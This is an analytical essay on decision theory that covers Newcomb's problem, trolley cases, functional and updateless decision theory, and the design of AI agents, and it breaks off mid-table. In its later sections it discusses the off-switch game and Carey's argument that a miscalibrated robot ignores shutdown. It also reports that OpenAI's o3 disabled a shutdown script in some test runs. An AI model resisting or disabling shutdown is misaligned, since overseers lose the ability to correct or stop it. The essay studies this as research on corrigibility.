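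They trace much of the disagreement to doubt about whether her choice can influence what is in the opaque box. If she is walking out with that box and someone offers her another $1,000, nobody thinks she should refuse. But if the box is on a distant stage, the predictor also works as a magician and she can hear someone moving under the floor, she would be foolish to rule out a trick. Suppose the trick would fill the box if she takes only that box and empty it if she takes both. By taking one box, she gains $999,000 if there is a trick and loses $1,000 if there isn't. Even under causal decision theory, she should therefore take one box if she thinks the chance of a trick is above 1 in 1,000.

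This makes the comparison with an incompleteness theorem look too strong, because causal decision theory can deal with her doubt once she puts a probability on it. But it also shows that much depends on a detail readers may not believe. The same doubt matters outside the puzzle. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. If he had been right, cancer would have given people who enjoyed smoking no reason to quit. Schmidtz and Wright recommend that someone unsure whether he was right draw up a table with "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking does not cause cancer" as the states. Smoking no longer dominates in that table, and she can see which fact she needs to find out.

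### Ten-dollar games

In an online discussion in 2009, a critic complained that theorists had made their cases too extreme to be useful. The critic's example was a person who arrives on time for a date, finds nobody there, and has to decide how long to wait. Most people would send a message or fall back on a customary waiting time. A theorist who wants a formal answer keeps ruling out such ordinary solutions until the case contains perfect predictors and billions of lives. The critic thought that such models are brittle, because a small change to an extreme dilemma can change its answer completely, whereas moving a planet by a millimetre in a model of the solar system hardly changes the prediction for the next second. For instance, one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma sets humanity against a hostile machine that wants only paperclips, and it stops being a dilemma if people can bargain with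 the machine or give it some paperclips.

The critic proposed that anyone who invents a dilemma should first restate it as a parlour game that ordinary people could play for about ten dollars. An inventor who cannot do this has learned something about the dilemma.

Others defended simple models, arguing that someone who gets a simple imaginary choice wrong is unlikely to do better with a complicated real one. One participant compared the cases to unit tests, which programmers use to check a small part of a program separately from the rest. Failing a unit test shows that something needs fixing, even though passing one does not show that the program is useful. Another pointed out that a model ought to be unstable where the world is, so if a real decision depends on a tiny difference, the model should show that.

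Newcomb's problem does better on the ten-dollar test than one might expect. If the prizes are $10 and one cent, the threshold is still 50.05 per cent, and a friend who knows the player well could probably predict more accurately than that. The problem is fragile in another way, because a causal decision theorist should change her answer if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a trick. The test is useful because it separates details that don't affect the answer, such as the predictor's near-perfection, from those that do.

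Another participant in the discussion had changed her mind about extreme cases. As a graduate student in philosophy, she had refused to engage with trolley problems because nobody faces such choices. After two years she left to work on reducing risks to human survival, and found that the cases were relevant. To decide how the world should develop on a large scale, or even how to give aid to Africa, she needed general views about trade-offs, which she could not get from intuitions about what makes a good friendship. But she suspected that she had also refused because thinking about such cases seemed to weaken her moral concern, and this still worried her. Perhaps we learn what "right" means from ordinary examples and lose our sense of it after considering too many borderline ones. Her experience is good evidence that these cases can bear on real work, but it doesn't show whether people who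 study them choose better.

### Two professors

The worry about borderline cases is widespread. Kleingeld's *Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem* cites several writers, including Gigerenzer and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who think moral intuitions become unreliable in artificial situations. Norcross (2008) objects that few people share some of the judgements Kamm relies on most. He thinks surveys can also cast doubt on such judgements, and mentions Peter Unger's four-option version of the trolley problem.

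*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short play, gives decision theorists a similar reason to worry. Professor Causey works in a building where the electrical outlets scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If an outlet predicts that he will touch it, it gives him a shock if he does and a worse one if he doesn't. If it predicts that he won't touch it, it never shocks him, and it plays a pleasant melody if he does touch it. Touching is better for him in both cases, so he puts his finger in every outlet he passes. The predictions are extremely accurate, so he gets a shock every time, while visitors who walk past get none.

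His colleague, Professor Evidentia, is about to give a visitor a painful shock for the visitor's own good. A week earlier, a device predicted whether she would do this. If it predicted that she would not, it immediately gave the visitor 20 shocks. The table shows how many shocks the visitor receives in total.

| | Device predicted a shock | Device predicted no shock |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentia gives the shock | 1 | 21 |
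| Evidentia does not | 0 | 20 |

Because the device is nearly always right, Evidentia expects the total to be 1 if she gives the shock and 20 if she does not. The visitor remembers what happened last week and tries to tell her, but Evidentia covers her ears. Whatever she learned, she would see that a shock today could only add to the total, so she would refrain. The device would almost certainly have predicted this and given the visitor 20 shocks.

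The two professors' situations have the same structure. Causey does the equivalent of taking both boxes, and Evidentia the equivalent of taking one. Anyone tempted to call both irrational therefore needs a decision theory that treats two choices of the same kind differently, and almost no decision theorist holds one. Elga suspects that the details of the stories mislead us in at least one case. For example, we may not quite believe that the outlets are special, and if they might be ordinary, Causey should leave them alone. He concludes that the defenders of each theory should also explain why the opposite intuition is so tempting.

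The play is a good reason to distrust a strong reaction to a single story. But it took another invented story to expose the problem, and a reader who knew only Causey's story would have had no reason to doubt their verdict on him.

### Trolleys and ambulances

In *What does matter?*, the legal scholar Barbara Fried (2012) objects to what trolley problems leave out. In these cases, the outcomes are certain, the agent is an individual who chooses only once, and the possible victims are identifiable people close by. Outside crime, nearly all the harm people do to others comes from useful activities that put unidentified people at some risk. Kleingeld reports that the philosopher Allen Wood also criticises the cases for leaving out the details and uncertainties of real choices.

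In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015), Fried argues that many principles drawn from such cases add up harms and benefits under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risks. Suppose a city's ambulances make 500,000 journeys a year and save 2,000 lives, and each journey has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a pedestrian. The journeys will kill about five pedestrians a year. If "do not kill one person to save others" forbids any risk of killing, the city has to close the service. If it forbids only killing that is certain, it doesn't apply to any of the journeys, although the chance of at least one death in a year is above 99 per cent. If it allows the journeys because 2,000 is far more than five, the city is adding up lives, which the principle was meant to prevent.

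A defender of abstract cases can reply that experiments always leave things out, and that she can restore the uncertainty a little at a time, first by making one death merely probable and then by repeating the choice. She can also point out that if the doctor must not kill his healthy patient, it is not always right to bring about the greater good, whatever we conclude about ambulances. But Fried is right that a principle that fits every trolley case may be useless for decisions about ambulances, and its supporters can find this out only by testing it on those decisions.

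Stipulated cases also provide no practice in finding other options, which often takes most of the effort in a real decision. A real driver might sound the horn or try to derail the trolley, but a student who suggested either in a seminar would be told that she had missed the point.

### Is the predictor unfair?

People who take one box leave with $900,000 on average, and people who take two leave with $101,000. Evidential theorists therefore often ask causal theorists why they aren't rich. Causal theorists usually reply that the two groups never had the same opportunities. Someone who takes both boxes and finds only $1,000 could not have got a million by taking one, because the opaque box was already empty. Some causal theorists also seem to suggest that the predictor rewards people for being irrational.

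Greene (2018) rejects that suggestion in *Success-First Decision Theories*. The predictor responds to the choice he expects, whatever the reason for it, so a person who takes one box out of superstition will usually get the million too. Greene accepts that some tests would be unfair. If a demon killed everyone who believed in causal decision theory, that would not count against the theory, just as a flu drug does not fail a trial if someone poisons the patients who receive it.

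Greene treats a thought experiment as an ordinary experiment, in which the investigator varies one thing, controls the rest and looks at the effect. He thinks the two sides disagree about what to vary. If we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. In Joyce's version of the story, a psychologist offers you $1,000, having put a million dollars in your bank account last Friday if he predicted that you would refuse. Refusing now cannot put anything in the account. If we instead vary the decision theory that a person follows, starting before the prediction, people whose theory tells them to take one box do better, because the predictor takes their way of choosing into account.

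Greene prefers to judge theories by their results, and credits the approach to Schelling. In one of Schelling's games, two people in separate rooms win a prize if both say "heads" or both say "tails". The players cannot derive a choice from the payoffs, and if they choose at random they win half the time. In practice a large majority say "heads". If 80 per cent do so, someone who says "heads" wins 80 per cent of the time. Schelling thought a rule that succeeds in this way is rational, wherever it comes from.

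By this standard evidential decision theory fails too. Suppose both boxes are transparent. Under either theory, a woman who can see the contents should take both boxes, so an accurate predictor usually leaves her with $1,000. People committed to taking one box whatever they see usually find the million there. But if the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, one in ten of them will find that box empty and have to leave the visible $1,000 behind. Gallow notes that Greene defends the equivalent choice even when the box is empty. Greene examines several theories meant to produce such results and finds none entirely satisfactory, though he thinks a newer one, functional decision theory, may solve a problem with one of them.

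Greene is right that the predictor isn't rigged against a theory, but this does not settle what the woman in front of the empty box should do. Although people like her do well on average, she has already missed the million and can only choose between $1,000 and nothing. The average matters to someone who can still decide, before the prediction, what kind of chooser to be. Causal theorists can agree that such a person should become someone who takes one box, since this would help cause the million to be there. Greene himself accepts that if the predictor made his prediction before the woman was born, her decision theory cannot have influenced it, so the case does not test how well that theory works.

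### Verdicts and reasons

When a principle and a verdict conflict, one can also give up the verdict, as Joyce does in a case Gallow describes. You have to drink one of two vials. A predictor who is right 60 per cent of the time has poisoned the one she expected you to choose. For a small fee you can let a coin toss decide, and she cannot predict how the coin will land. Your chance of drinking the poison is 60 per cent if you choose for yourself and 50 per cent if you use the coin, so most people would want to pay.

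Under Joyce's version of causal decision theory, you should not pay for the coin. If you lean towards the left vial, that is evidence that the poison is there, so you lean back towards the right. You end up equally likely to choose either vial, and each then seems 50 per cent likely to be poisoned, so paying for the coin gains you nothing. Joyce thinks people who want to pay are confusing this choice with one in which they decide now whether to use the coin or let their future selves pick a vial. He agrees that they should pay in that case. Gallow would like to be convinced, but he cannot see why the difference should matter.

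Joyce and Gallow both use what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our principles and verdicts to fit each other until they agree. An essay published online in March 2026 argues that verdicts cannot play the role this method gives them. In its example, a clever friend plays an unfamiliar dice game at a casino. He cannot work out the odds, but it seems obvious to him that he should play, so he concludes that he must be likely to win. He has used his decision to justify the beliefs that were supposed to justify it. Similarly, the verdict that you should pay for the coin is only a claim that the reasons for paying are stronger, so it cannot be an additional reason for paying.

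The author still thinks that verdicts can help us find reasons. Our reaction to Joe's choice of career, for instance, suggests the idea that an act is not worth doing just because it would be good news. We should then ask whether that idea is convincing in itself. A strong verdict might also reflect good reasons that nobody has yet put into words, but the author replies that we would need grounds for trusting our verdicts, such as a record of past successes, and that nobody has produced such a record for problems like these.

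A defender of reflective equilibrium can answer that principles also rest on intuitions, and that many look convincing only until someone thinks of the right case. "Choose the dominant option" seems certain until we apply it to smoke alarms. The author has a partial reply: the case works by revealing a reason (an alarm affects the chance of a serious fire), and that reason is then enough to support the conclusion. This is true for smoke alarms and for Joe, where the two methods reach the same conclusion.

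Principles and intuitions diverge when a verdict remains strong but nobody can find a reason for it. Many people are sure that a malaria charity does more good overall than one that grants wishes to sick children, even after they accept that they cannot estimate the long-run effects of either. The author's argument is persuasive here, because nobody has observed those effects and had a chance to learn from mistakes about them. The verdict may be right for another reason, such as a special duty to prevent the deaths we can foresee, but then the donor should defend that duty directly. The verdict about the vials has better support, because people who choose for themselves drink the poison more often, and a causal theorist has to explain why that should not count.

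### From one case to many

A single possible case is enough to refute a principle that is supposed to always hold, if we accept the verdict about the case. A case can also show that two of our beliefs conflict, as Elga's play does. But it doesn't show how often such situations arise, which matters to anyone deciding whether to worry about the exception. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* describes voting as perhaps the most realistic example of such a problem, because a large electorate probably includes people who think as you do. Gallow adds the example of Calvinists, who believe that God decided long ago whom to save. Resisting temptation cannot change that decision, but they may take their resistance as a sign that they are among the saved.

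Suppose a voter values her party's victory at 1,000 and avoiding the trouble of voting at 1, and her vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the election. Under causal decision theory, the expected benefit of her vote is only 0.001, so she should stay at home unless she has other reasons to vote. But suppose her decision to vote is also evidence that similar people will vote, and raises the probability of her party's victory from 50 to 51 per cent. Under evidential decision theory, the expected benefit is then 10, so she should vote. The two theories disagree whenever her decision, as evidence, raises that probability by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

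Gallow reports that Bermúdez doubts whether such disagreements ever happen in real life. Bermúdez argues that in realistic cases people can learn everything relevant before they act, so their choice gives them no new evidence. A voter who has read the polls and noticed how keen she feels may already have allowed for what her own decision to vote suggests about other people's turnout. Someone would have to study elections to find out whether a tenth of a point is left over, because that depends on voters and what they know.

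## Designing artificial agents

A computer program could already face a true Newcomb problem, even if Bermúdez is right that people never do, because anyone with a copy of the program can run it on the same data and find out what it will choose. The people who build it can also write down its utilities instead of inferring them from its choices between lotteries. This weakens the objection that nobody can supply the inputs but does not remove it.

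A writer called jaek comes round to part of this view in *Thoughts from a Two Boxer* (2019). For most of the post, jaek argues that theorists worry too much about predictors. People predict one another from how people generally behave, a person's record and what she says she intends. Nobody has yet had to choose while someone else ran an accurate simulation of her. If predictors use her record and she expects to meet them often, she should take one box to protect it, but that is ordinary reasoning about reputation. A predictor that simulates the chooser seemed unfair to jaek. At the end of the post, however, jaek notices that an AI system is a program on somebody's computer, and that its creators could keep copies and run them to see what it will do.

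Developers already test software to predict how it will behave. Suppose a bank runs a trading program a thousand times on invented data, and gives it access to real accounts only if it never exceeds its limits. If the program cannot distinguish the test from real use, the bank can predict very accurately how it will behave with real accounts.

One reader of the post defended unrealistic cases by comparing them to cubic equations. The standard formula can involve square roots of negative numbers even when every solution is a real number, and refusing to use them makes the problem harder. A theory that covers simulated choosers might likewise be simpler for choosers who are not simulated. But mathematicians can check a solution by substituting it into the equation, and decision theorists have no test that simple.

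### Advice and design

An adviser takes the chooser's present beliefs and options as given and asks which act is best. Someone designing a program must instead decide which procedure to install, judging it by its average results over all the situations it may face.

In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, someone who can see that the million is missing should take the $1,000 under both causal and evidential decision theory. A designer who expects a predictor to examine her program makes her choice before the predictor decides whether to put the million in its box. Even if she is a causal decision theorist, she should build a program that takes only that box, because her code will cause the predictor to put the money there.

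Theorists who give opposite advice may therefore write the same code, but they still disagree about some designs. Suppose a predictor has studied the programmer's earlier work and has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. The new code cannot change what is in the box, so a causal theorist will make the program take both boxes, while an evidential theorist may make it take only the opaque one.

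A designer also has to check that a case fits the program she puts into it. Take Fisher's suggestion that a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Suppose she simulates a thousand people who enjoy smoking and follow causal decision theory. They all smoke, with or without the gene, so among them smoking is no evidence of cancer. If she tells them that smokers like them are more likely to have the gene, she gives them a false belief and can't fairly blame their decision theory for the result. The transparent boxes case fits any program, since a predictor can examine the program and fill the box accordingly. An adviser has less reason to exclude cases like Fisher's, because real people are often wrong about themselves and still need advice.

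### Programs that read each other

Unlike two people, two programs that play a Prisoner's Dilemma once can make their choices depend on each other's, if each receives the other's code before it moves. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in 2004. Each player submits a program, and the two programs form a "program equilibrium" if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

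A very short program is enough for cooperation. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. If one submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so her opponent's program defects and she gets at most 1. She has no reason to switch, provided that she prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection and mutual defection to cooperating alone. The argument requires only this ranking, and the players don't need a second round or a court to enforce cooperation.

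But matching the text exactly is fragile. If one programmer adds a blank line or renames a variable, both programs defect, even though the changed program works the same way as before. The programmers could try to check whether the two programs behave alike, but no general method can determine that for every pair of programs. They could agree on the text in advance, but only if they can communicate. A pair of programs that always defect is also an equilibrium.

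Caspar Oesterheld, who works on cooperation between AI systems, later proposed a more robust program. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and makes the same move. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulated copy cooperates without simulating further. Every program in the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate. With a 5 per cent probability, the chain averages about 20 programs. The two programs can be written in different languages.

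Against Oesterheld's program, a player who always defects gets 5 in 5 per cent of games and 1 in the rest. Her average is 1.2, less than the 3 she would get by always cooperating. She could also submit a program that decides by tossing a coin. With the usual payoffs, this earns about 2.3, which is still less than 3. But if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 9 instead of 5, the coin-tossing program earns about 3.4, and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Oesterheld's program works despite differences in the code, but the designer now has to know something about the size of the payoffs as well as their order.

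Both programs also work only if each player knows that the code she has read is the code that will make the move. Two companies that run the same model could compare their files, but either could show one file and run another.

### The off switch

A designer who is unsure what people want may prefer a program that lets them stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines when a program would have a reason to allow this. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot's utility is the value of the result to the human, but the robot does not know that value for certain.

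Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0.

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Wait for a human who never makes mistakes: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting for the human's decision is best here, and if the human never makes mistakes, it is no worse than acting at once or switching off, whatever the numbers are. If the action is good, the human allows it and the robot does as well as if it had acted at once. If the action is bad, the human stops it and the robot does as well as if it had switched itself off. This is a dominance argument, so the designer does not have to measure anything, but she has to assume that the human knows their own preferences and acts on them, that waiting does not itself lower the payoff, and that the robot's utility is the same as the human's.

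People make mistakes, so suppose the human decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e, or 6 − 14e. This is positive when e is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The limit depends on how confident the robot is that its plan is good.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, if the human never errs | Waiting is best if the human errs less than |
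|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% of the time |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting for the human's decision, and it does worse by waiting if there is any chance the human will err. The designer therefore has to keep the robot uncertain by the right amount.

Ryan Carey raised an objection to this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). People want an off switch mainly in case they have built the robot wrongly, but the same mistake may remove the robot's incentive to obey it. Suppose the action has a 60 per cent chance of being good, but a programming error makes the robot estimate 99 per cent, and the human errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting about 9.4, so it acts. Given the true chance, acting is worth −2 and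 waiting 5.3. Even if the human had already pressed the switch, the robot would still have estimated an 84 per cent chance that the action was good and attributed the press to human error.

Carey concluded that designers should look for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, for instance as long as one small and carefully checked part works. He is right that the off-switch game doesn't provide this. The game is useful for explaining why a well-built robot would not resist shutdown, but engineers also have to plan for robots that are badly built.

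### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed functional decision theory as a single rule for agents whom others can copy or predict. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal and later explained his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. As he describes the theory, an agent should ask what would happen if the theory itself recommended A or B to everyone in her position who follows it, rather than what would happen if she chose A or B.

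One of his examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma between Twinky and her clone. They each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. But if both follow functional decision theory, it recommends the same choice to both, so they will get either five years each or one year each, and they should stay silent.

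In another of Schwarz's examples, Stormy has discovered Donald's indiscretion and could blackmail him, but she blackmails people only if she expects them to pay. Under functional decision theory, Donald should refuse to pay, because people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz thinks refusing is insane if Stormy has already demanded a single dollar and exposure would ruin Donald. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

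Whether a designer should build an agent that refuses to pay depends on the size of the demand and the accuracy of the predictor. Suppose ruin is as bad for Donald as losing $100,000, and Stormy predicts correctly with probability p. Someone who always pays a demand of $10,000 loses $10,000p on average, and someone who always refuses loses $100,000(1 − p). Refusing is the better policy if p is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If she demands only $1, p has to be above 99.999 per cent. The verdict in Schwarz's case therefore holds only if the predictor is almost never wrong, and few designers would expect their program to meet such a predictor. The case for building an agent that refuses is much stronger when the demand is larger.

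Schwarz agrees that an engineer might reasonably choose a decision rule by its results over an agent's lifetime. But he says those results depend on the environment, since someone could punish agents for following functional decision theory. He also thinks the theory takes account of more than an agent's own results. In one case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended against it, he would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable existence to none, so the theory recommends having children, although his decision cannot affect his own birth.

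A more technical objection is that functional decision theory is incomplete. What the theory recommends in a given case is a mathematical fact. If it recommends A, then "it recommends B" is a mathematical falsehood, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including any claim about what the box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as the main open question for their theory. A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by writing two versions of a program, running each against the predictor and comparing the results. The program itself cannot avoid it this way, because it has to work out what would follow if its own code returned something other than what it returns.

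Schwarz suggests changing the agent's utilities instead of its decision theory. If Twinky cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own, what matters to her is the total. If the clone stays silent, the total is 2 years if Twinky also stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 years either way. Silence is never worse, so causal decision theory allows her to stay silent. Likewise, if Donald is proud enough to prefer ruining Stormy to paying her, he will refuse to pay, and she has no reason to threaten him.

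A designer writes an agent's utilities, so she can make it value the other player's payoff as much as its own. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, however, such an agent will cooperate even with a stranger who always defects, because cooperating gives the two players a total of 5 and defecting gives them 2. An agent that follows functional decision theory would defect against that stranger. Schwarz's agent would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He thinks this hardly matters because such situations practically never arise in a world like ours, but that assumption is less safe for a program that its owners can copy.

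According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Wei Dai proposed a closely related theory, updateless decision theory, in 2009, and an agent who follows it does what she would have committed to before making any observations. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. If the coin lands tails, she should pay even though she gets nothing for it, because before the toss a commitment to pay had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

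This calculation depends on the probability she initially gave to heads. If that had been below 1 in 101, she should refuse. One half is the obvious choice for a coin. But a program may also be uncertain about mathematics or about what kind of world it is in, and its designer has to choose probabilities for these possibilities before the program has any evidence. Harsanyi's players needed a similar set of starting probabilities, which no actual person ever held.

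### What the research is for

Some people who study decision theory say their aim is roughly to install the right theory in a machine, while others deny that they are writing a specification. *Desiderata for decision theory* says the subject is for directing a reasoning process, or an autonomous agent, towards particular goals. Bensinger, in *Comment on decision theory*, explains that MIRI does not work on the subject to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". Its researchers study puzzles about hypothetical choices and coordination because these reveal "holes or anomalies" in the present understanding of good reasoning.

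Bensinger compares decision theory to probability theory. Someone might use trial and error to build a machine that reasons well about chances without understanding probability, as evolution did with people. But they would be "flying blind", unable to predict which designs would work or find the cause of a fault. Similarly, understanding the law of gravity helps an engineer plan a rocket's flight, even though it is little help in bolting the rocket together.

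Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has given a more cautious list. He thinks research on decision theory is useful for:

- learning about the nature of rationality and of philosophy itself
- understanding how an AI system could fail because of a flawed way of deciding
- making progress on connected puzzles, such as free will and uncertainty about mathematics
- putting human rationality on firmer foundations

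He does not think it is meant for:

- providing a correct theory that programmers could use as the target for a superintelligent AI
- helping to prove that a given AI is free from flaws in how it decides

Dai excludes these aims because he doubts that people will soon solve decision theory for good. They have no formal definition of a flaw, and any they wrote might itself be flawed. He would prefer an AI that can find and correct its own mistakes, and he compares this to looking for a method of factoring large numbers instead of factoring one by hand. A critic reasonably asked how anyone could trust an AI to remove its own flaws without being able to check that they were gone. Dai's answer depends on the hope that a roughly correct approach to philosophy will improve itself more reliably than a roughly correct decision theory would. He discussed the problem again in a later interview, Forethought's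 *Could AI help solve philosophy*.

None of these purposes requires measuring a person's utilities, so the original objection does not rule them out. The case that this research serves them better than other research would is weaker. Dai said he had not compared it with alternatives before he took it up, and he accepted that the lack of clear recent progress could count against it. Bensinger's comparison with gravity also assumes that the research will succeed. Physicists could test the law of gravity on planets long before anyone sent a rocket into space, but MIRI's researchers have had no similar record of confirmed predictions to show engineers.

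### Systems that learn

The robot in the off-switch game has a utility function that somebody wrote and probabilities that an engineer could read. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which developers train by adjusting billions of numbers until the network produces good results. A developer may write the score that guides training, but the finished network need not contain that score or any utilities.

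Bell and colleagues studied a simpler kind of learner in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). In reinforcement learning, a program tries various actions and shifts towards those that have brought the highest rewards. Suppose such a program plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly. The predictor knows how often the program takes one box, but not what it will do in a given round, and puts the million in the opaque box with the same frequency.

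| How often the program takes one box | Average when it takes one | Average when it takes both | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |
| 0% | – | $1,000 | $1,000 |

At every stage the program earns $1,000 more in the rounds when it takes both boxes. It therefore learns to take both more often, as causal decision theory recommends, although nobody programmed it to follow that theory. Its income falls from $900,100 to $1,000 a round. If the predictor could foresee the choice in each round, perhaps by running an exact copy with the same random numbers, the rounds with one box would pay $1 million and the program would learn to take one. It would also end up taking one box if the designer made many versions, compared their average earnings and kept the highest earners.

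Bell and colleagues proved that if any learner of the kind in the table settles on a policy, each action it takes must be the best one given that policy. In some environments no policy that meets this condition earns the most money, and in others the learner may never settle. So a designer can specify the right objective, here dollars, and still get a program that earns very little. This practical lesson from an abstract dilemma concerns the learning method and what the predictor knows, and a designer doesn't have to elicit either from anyone.

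Language models are harder to analyse. Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked models from several companies questions about Newcomb-like problems, some with answers that all decision theorists accept and others on which theorists disagree. The models' views on the disputed questions varied a good deal. Models that did better on the questions with accepted answers leaned more towards evidential decision theory, and each model's attitudes were fairly consistent across question types.

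This is evidence about what those models wrote, and companies have since replaced them. A model trained on philosophers' arguments may repeat one when given Newcomb's problem but reason quite differently when it negotiates with a copy of itself. To find out, someone would have to set up that negotiation so that the payoffs affect the model's actual task, without mentioning Newcomb.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) also tried to measure utilities in language models by asking them to choose between many pairs of outcomes. A single utility scale fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. An analyst would use the same procedure on a traveller, and it has the same weakness in both cases. A traveller or model that must pick one of two outcomes will pick one even without a stable preference between them. A good fit can help predict what the model will choose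 next in the same kind of test, but it does not show that the model calculates utilities or that it would choose the same way during a long task.

Some theorists expect capable systems to become utility maximisers in any case. *There are no coherence theorems* quotes several versions of the claim that any system either behaves as if it maximised expected utility or wastes resources, and argues that the theorems cited for it do not prove it. An agent might have no preference between a career in medicine and one in music, and still have none if medicine pays slightly more. It could then swap the better-paid medical job for music, and music for the worse-paid medical job, and end up worse off than it started. But it can avoid this loss, while its preferences remain incomplete, by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. A designer therefore cannot assume that training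 will supply the missing utilities.

A trained system can be very different from the robot in the off-switch game. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models simple mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 model disabled the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Its developers had not given it a probability that its plan was good or an estimate of human error, so nobody could look up which of the game's assumptions had failed. The model may simply have learned in training that finishing tasks earns rewards. Researchers can still use the game to choose what to vary in the next experiment. For example, they could test whether the model resists less when its instructions leave more doubt about what the user wants.

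### Writing down the objective

A designer who can write an agent's utilities directly still has to decide what they should be. In a passage that Bensinger quotes, Soares described the whole problem of AI as finding an action that scores highly on a function that takes the system's next action and returns how good the universe would be if the system took it. Decision theory is about the "if" and leaves open what "good" means. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, accordingly lists decision theory and the specification of values as separate problems.

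Suppose a designer builds a delivery robot that gets one point for each parcel. It could deliver 20 more parcels a day by driving through gardens, but it would break two fences. If she sets the penalty for a broken fence at 5 points, the shortcut gains 20 − 10 = 10 points and the robot takes it. If she sets it at 50, the shortcut loses 80 points and the robot stays on the road. The shortcut breaks even at a penalty of 10. Any number she enters gives the robot a definite utility for fences. But she is building it for the people who live there, so she has to know how much they mind broken fences to choose a number on the right side of 10.

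## Whether using the models improves discussion, decisions and forecasts

Many defenders of decision theory accept that the numbers in a decision table are often poor, but think people reason better when they have to write them down. For example, a designer who has to enter a penalty for broken fences may realise that she has never asked the residents how much they mind. The benefit they describe depends on what people do with the theory, so the evidence has to come from people who have used it.

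Practitioners call this work decision analysis. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, describe it as using the theory's ideal models to help people decide better, with an awareness of how people really judge. An analyst advising a firm on a research project would leave out some of the uncertainties, competitors' reactions and sources of value that a perfectly rational firm would consider, because a model that included them all would be too hard to build and solve. The test of her model, which she knows is incomplete, is whether the firm decides better with it than without it.

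### From software to conversation

Gilboa and colleagues place the uses of decision theory on a spectrum. At one end, a manager has software assign her 12 salespeople to territories. She doesn't need to understand how the software works, and if she thinks she has a better assignment, she is wrong.

Suppose a fund manager feels like buying a stock and asks a theorist whether it is a good idea. He does not know whether the price will rise, but he offers to work out what she would have to believe for the purchase to make sense. The stock costs $100, and she expects it to be worth either $150 or $60 in a year. She could instead earn $5 by investing the $100 safely. If she cares only about the average return, she should buy when 50p − 40(1 − p) is more than 5, where p is the probability of the higher price, so p must be above 50 per cent. She may decide that it is, or she may notice that she was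 relying on one memorable success with a similar company. The theorist adds that if the fund loses money, an explicit model with reasonable probabilities will look better to her boss than a gut feeling.

An executive at Facebook is considering whether to buy Instagram, which makes no money, but he isn't sure what his goal is. Asked by a theorist why he wants the company, he says it might draw away Facebook's users, and they agree that he is concerned about market share as a guide to long-run profit. He refuses to put probabilities on scenarios. He also rejects preparing for the worst case as paranoid, and says he has seen planners list 10 or 20 scenarios and then be surprised by something else. The theorist offers him a model that uses only past cases and assures him that there are many other models to choose from.

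That assurance is also a weakness, because if the executive can keep trying models until he feels comfortable with one, he can probably find one that supports what he already wanted to do. The fund manager could do the same by raising her estimate of p from 45 to 55 per cent. The exercise tests their reasoning only if they commit to a model and its inputs before they see the result, or if someone else can challenge their changes. The conversations are also invented. The executive's most useful discovery came from the question "So why buy them?", which a sensible colleague might have asked without studying decision theory.

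### Objectives that nobody has stated

Jessica Hullman, who recommends trying several utility functions when nobody can agree on one, also replies to critics that anyone who evaluates people's decisions has already assumed some objective, and that decision theory only requires them to state it. She complains that many studies draw conclusions about the quality of AI-assisted decisions without defining what people were supposed to achieve.

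Suppose a researcher compares two doctors who each examine 100 patients, of whom 10 have cancer.

| | Cancers missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
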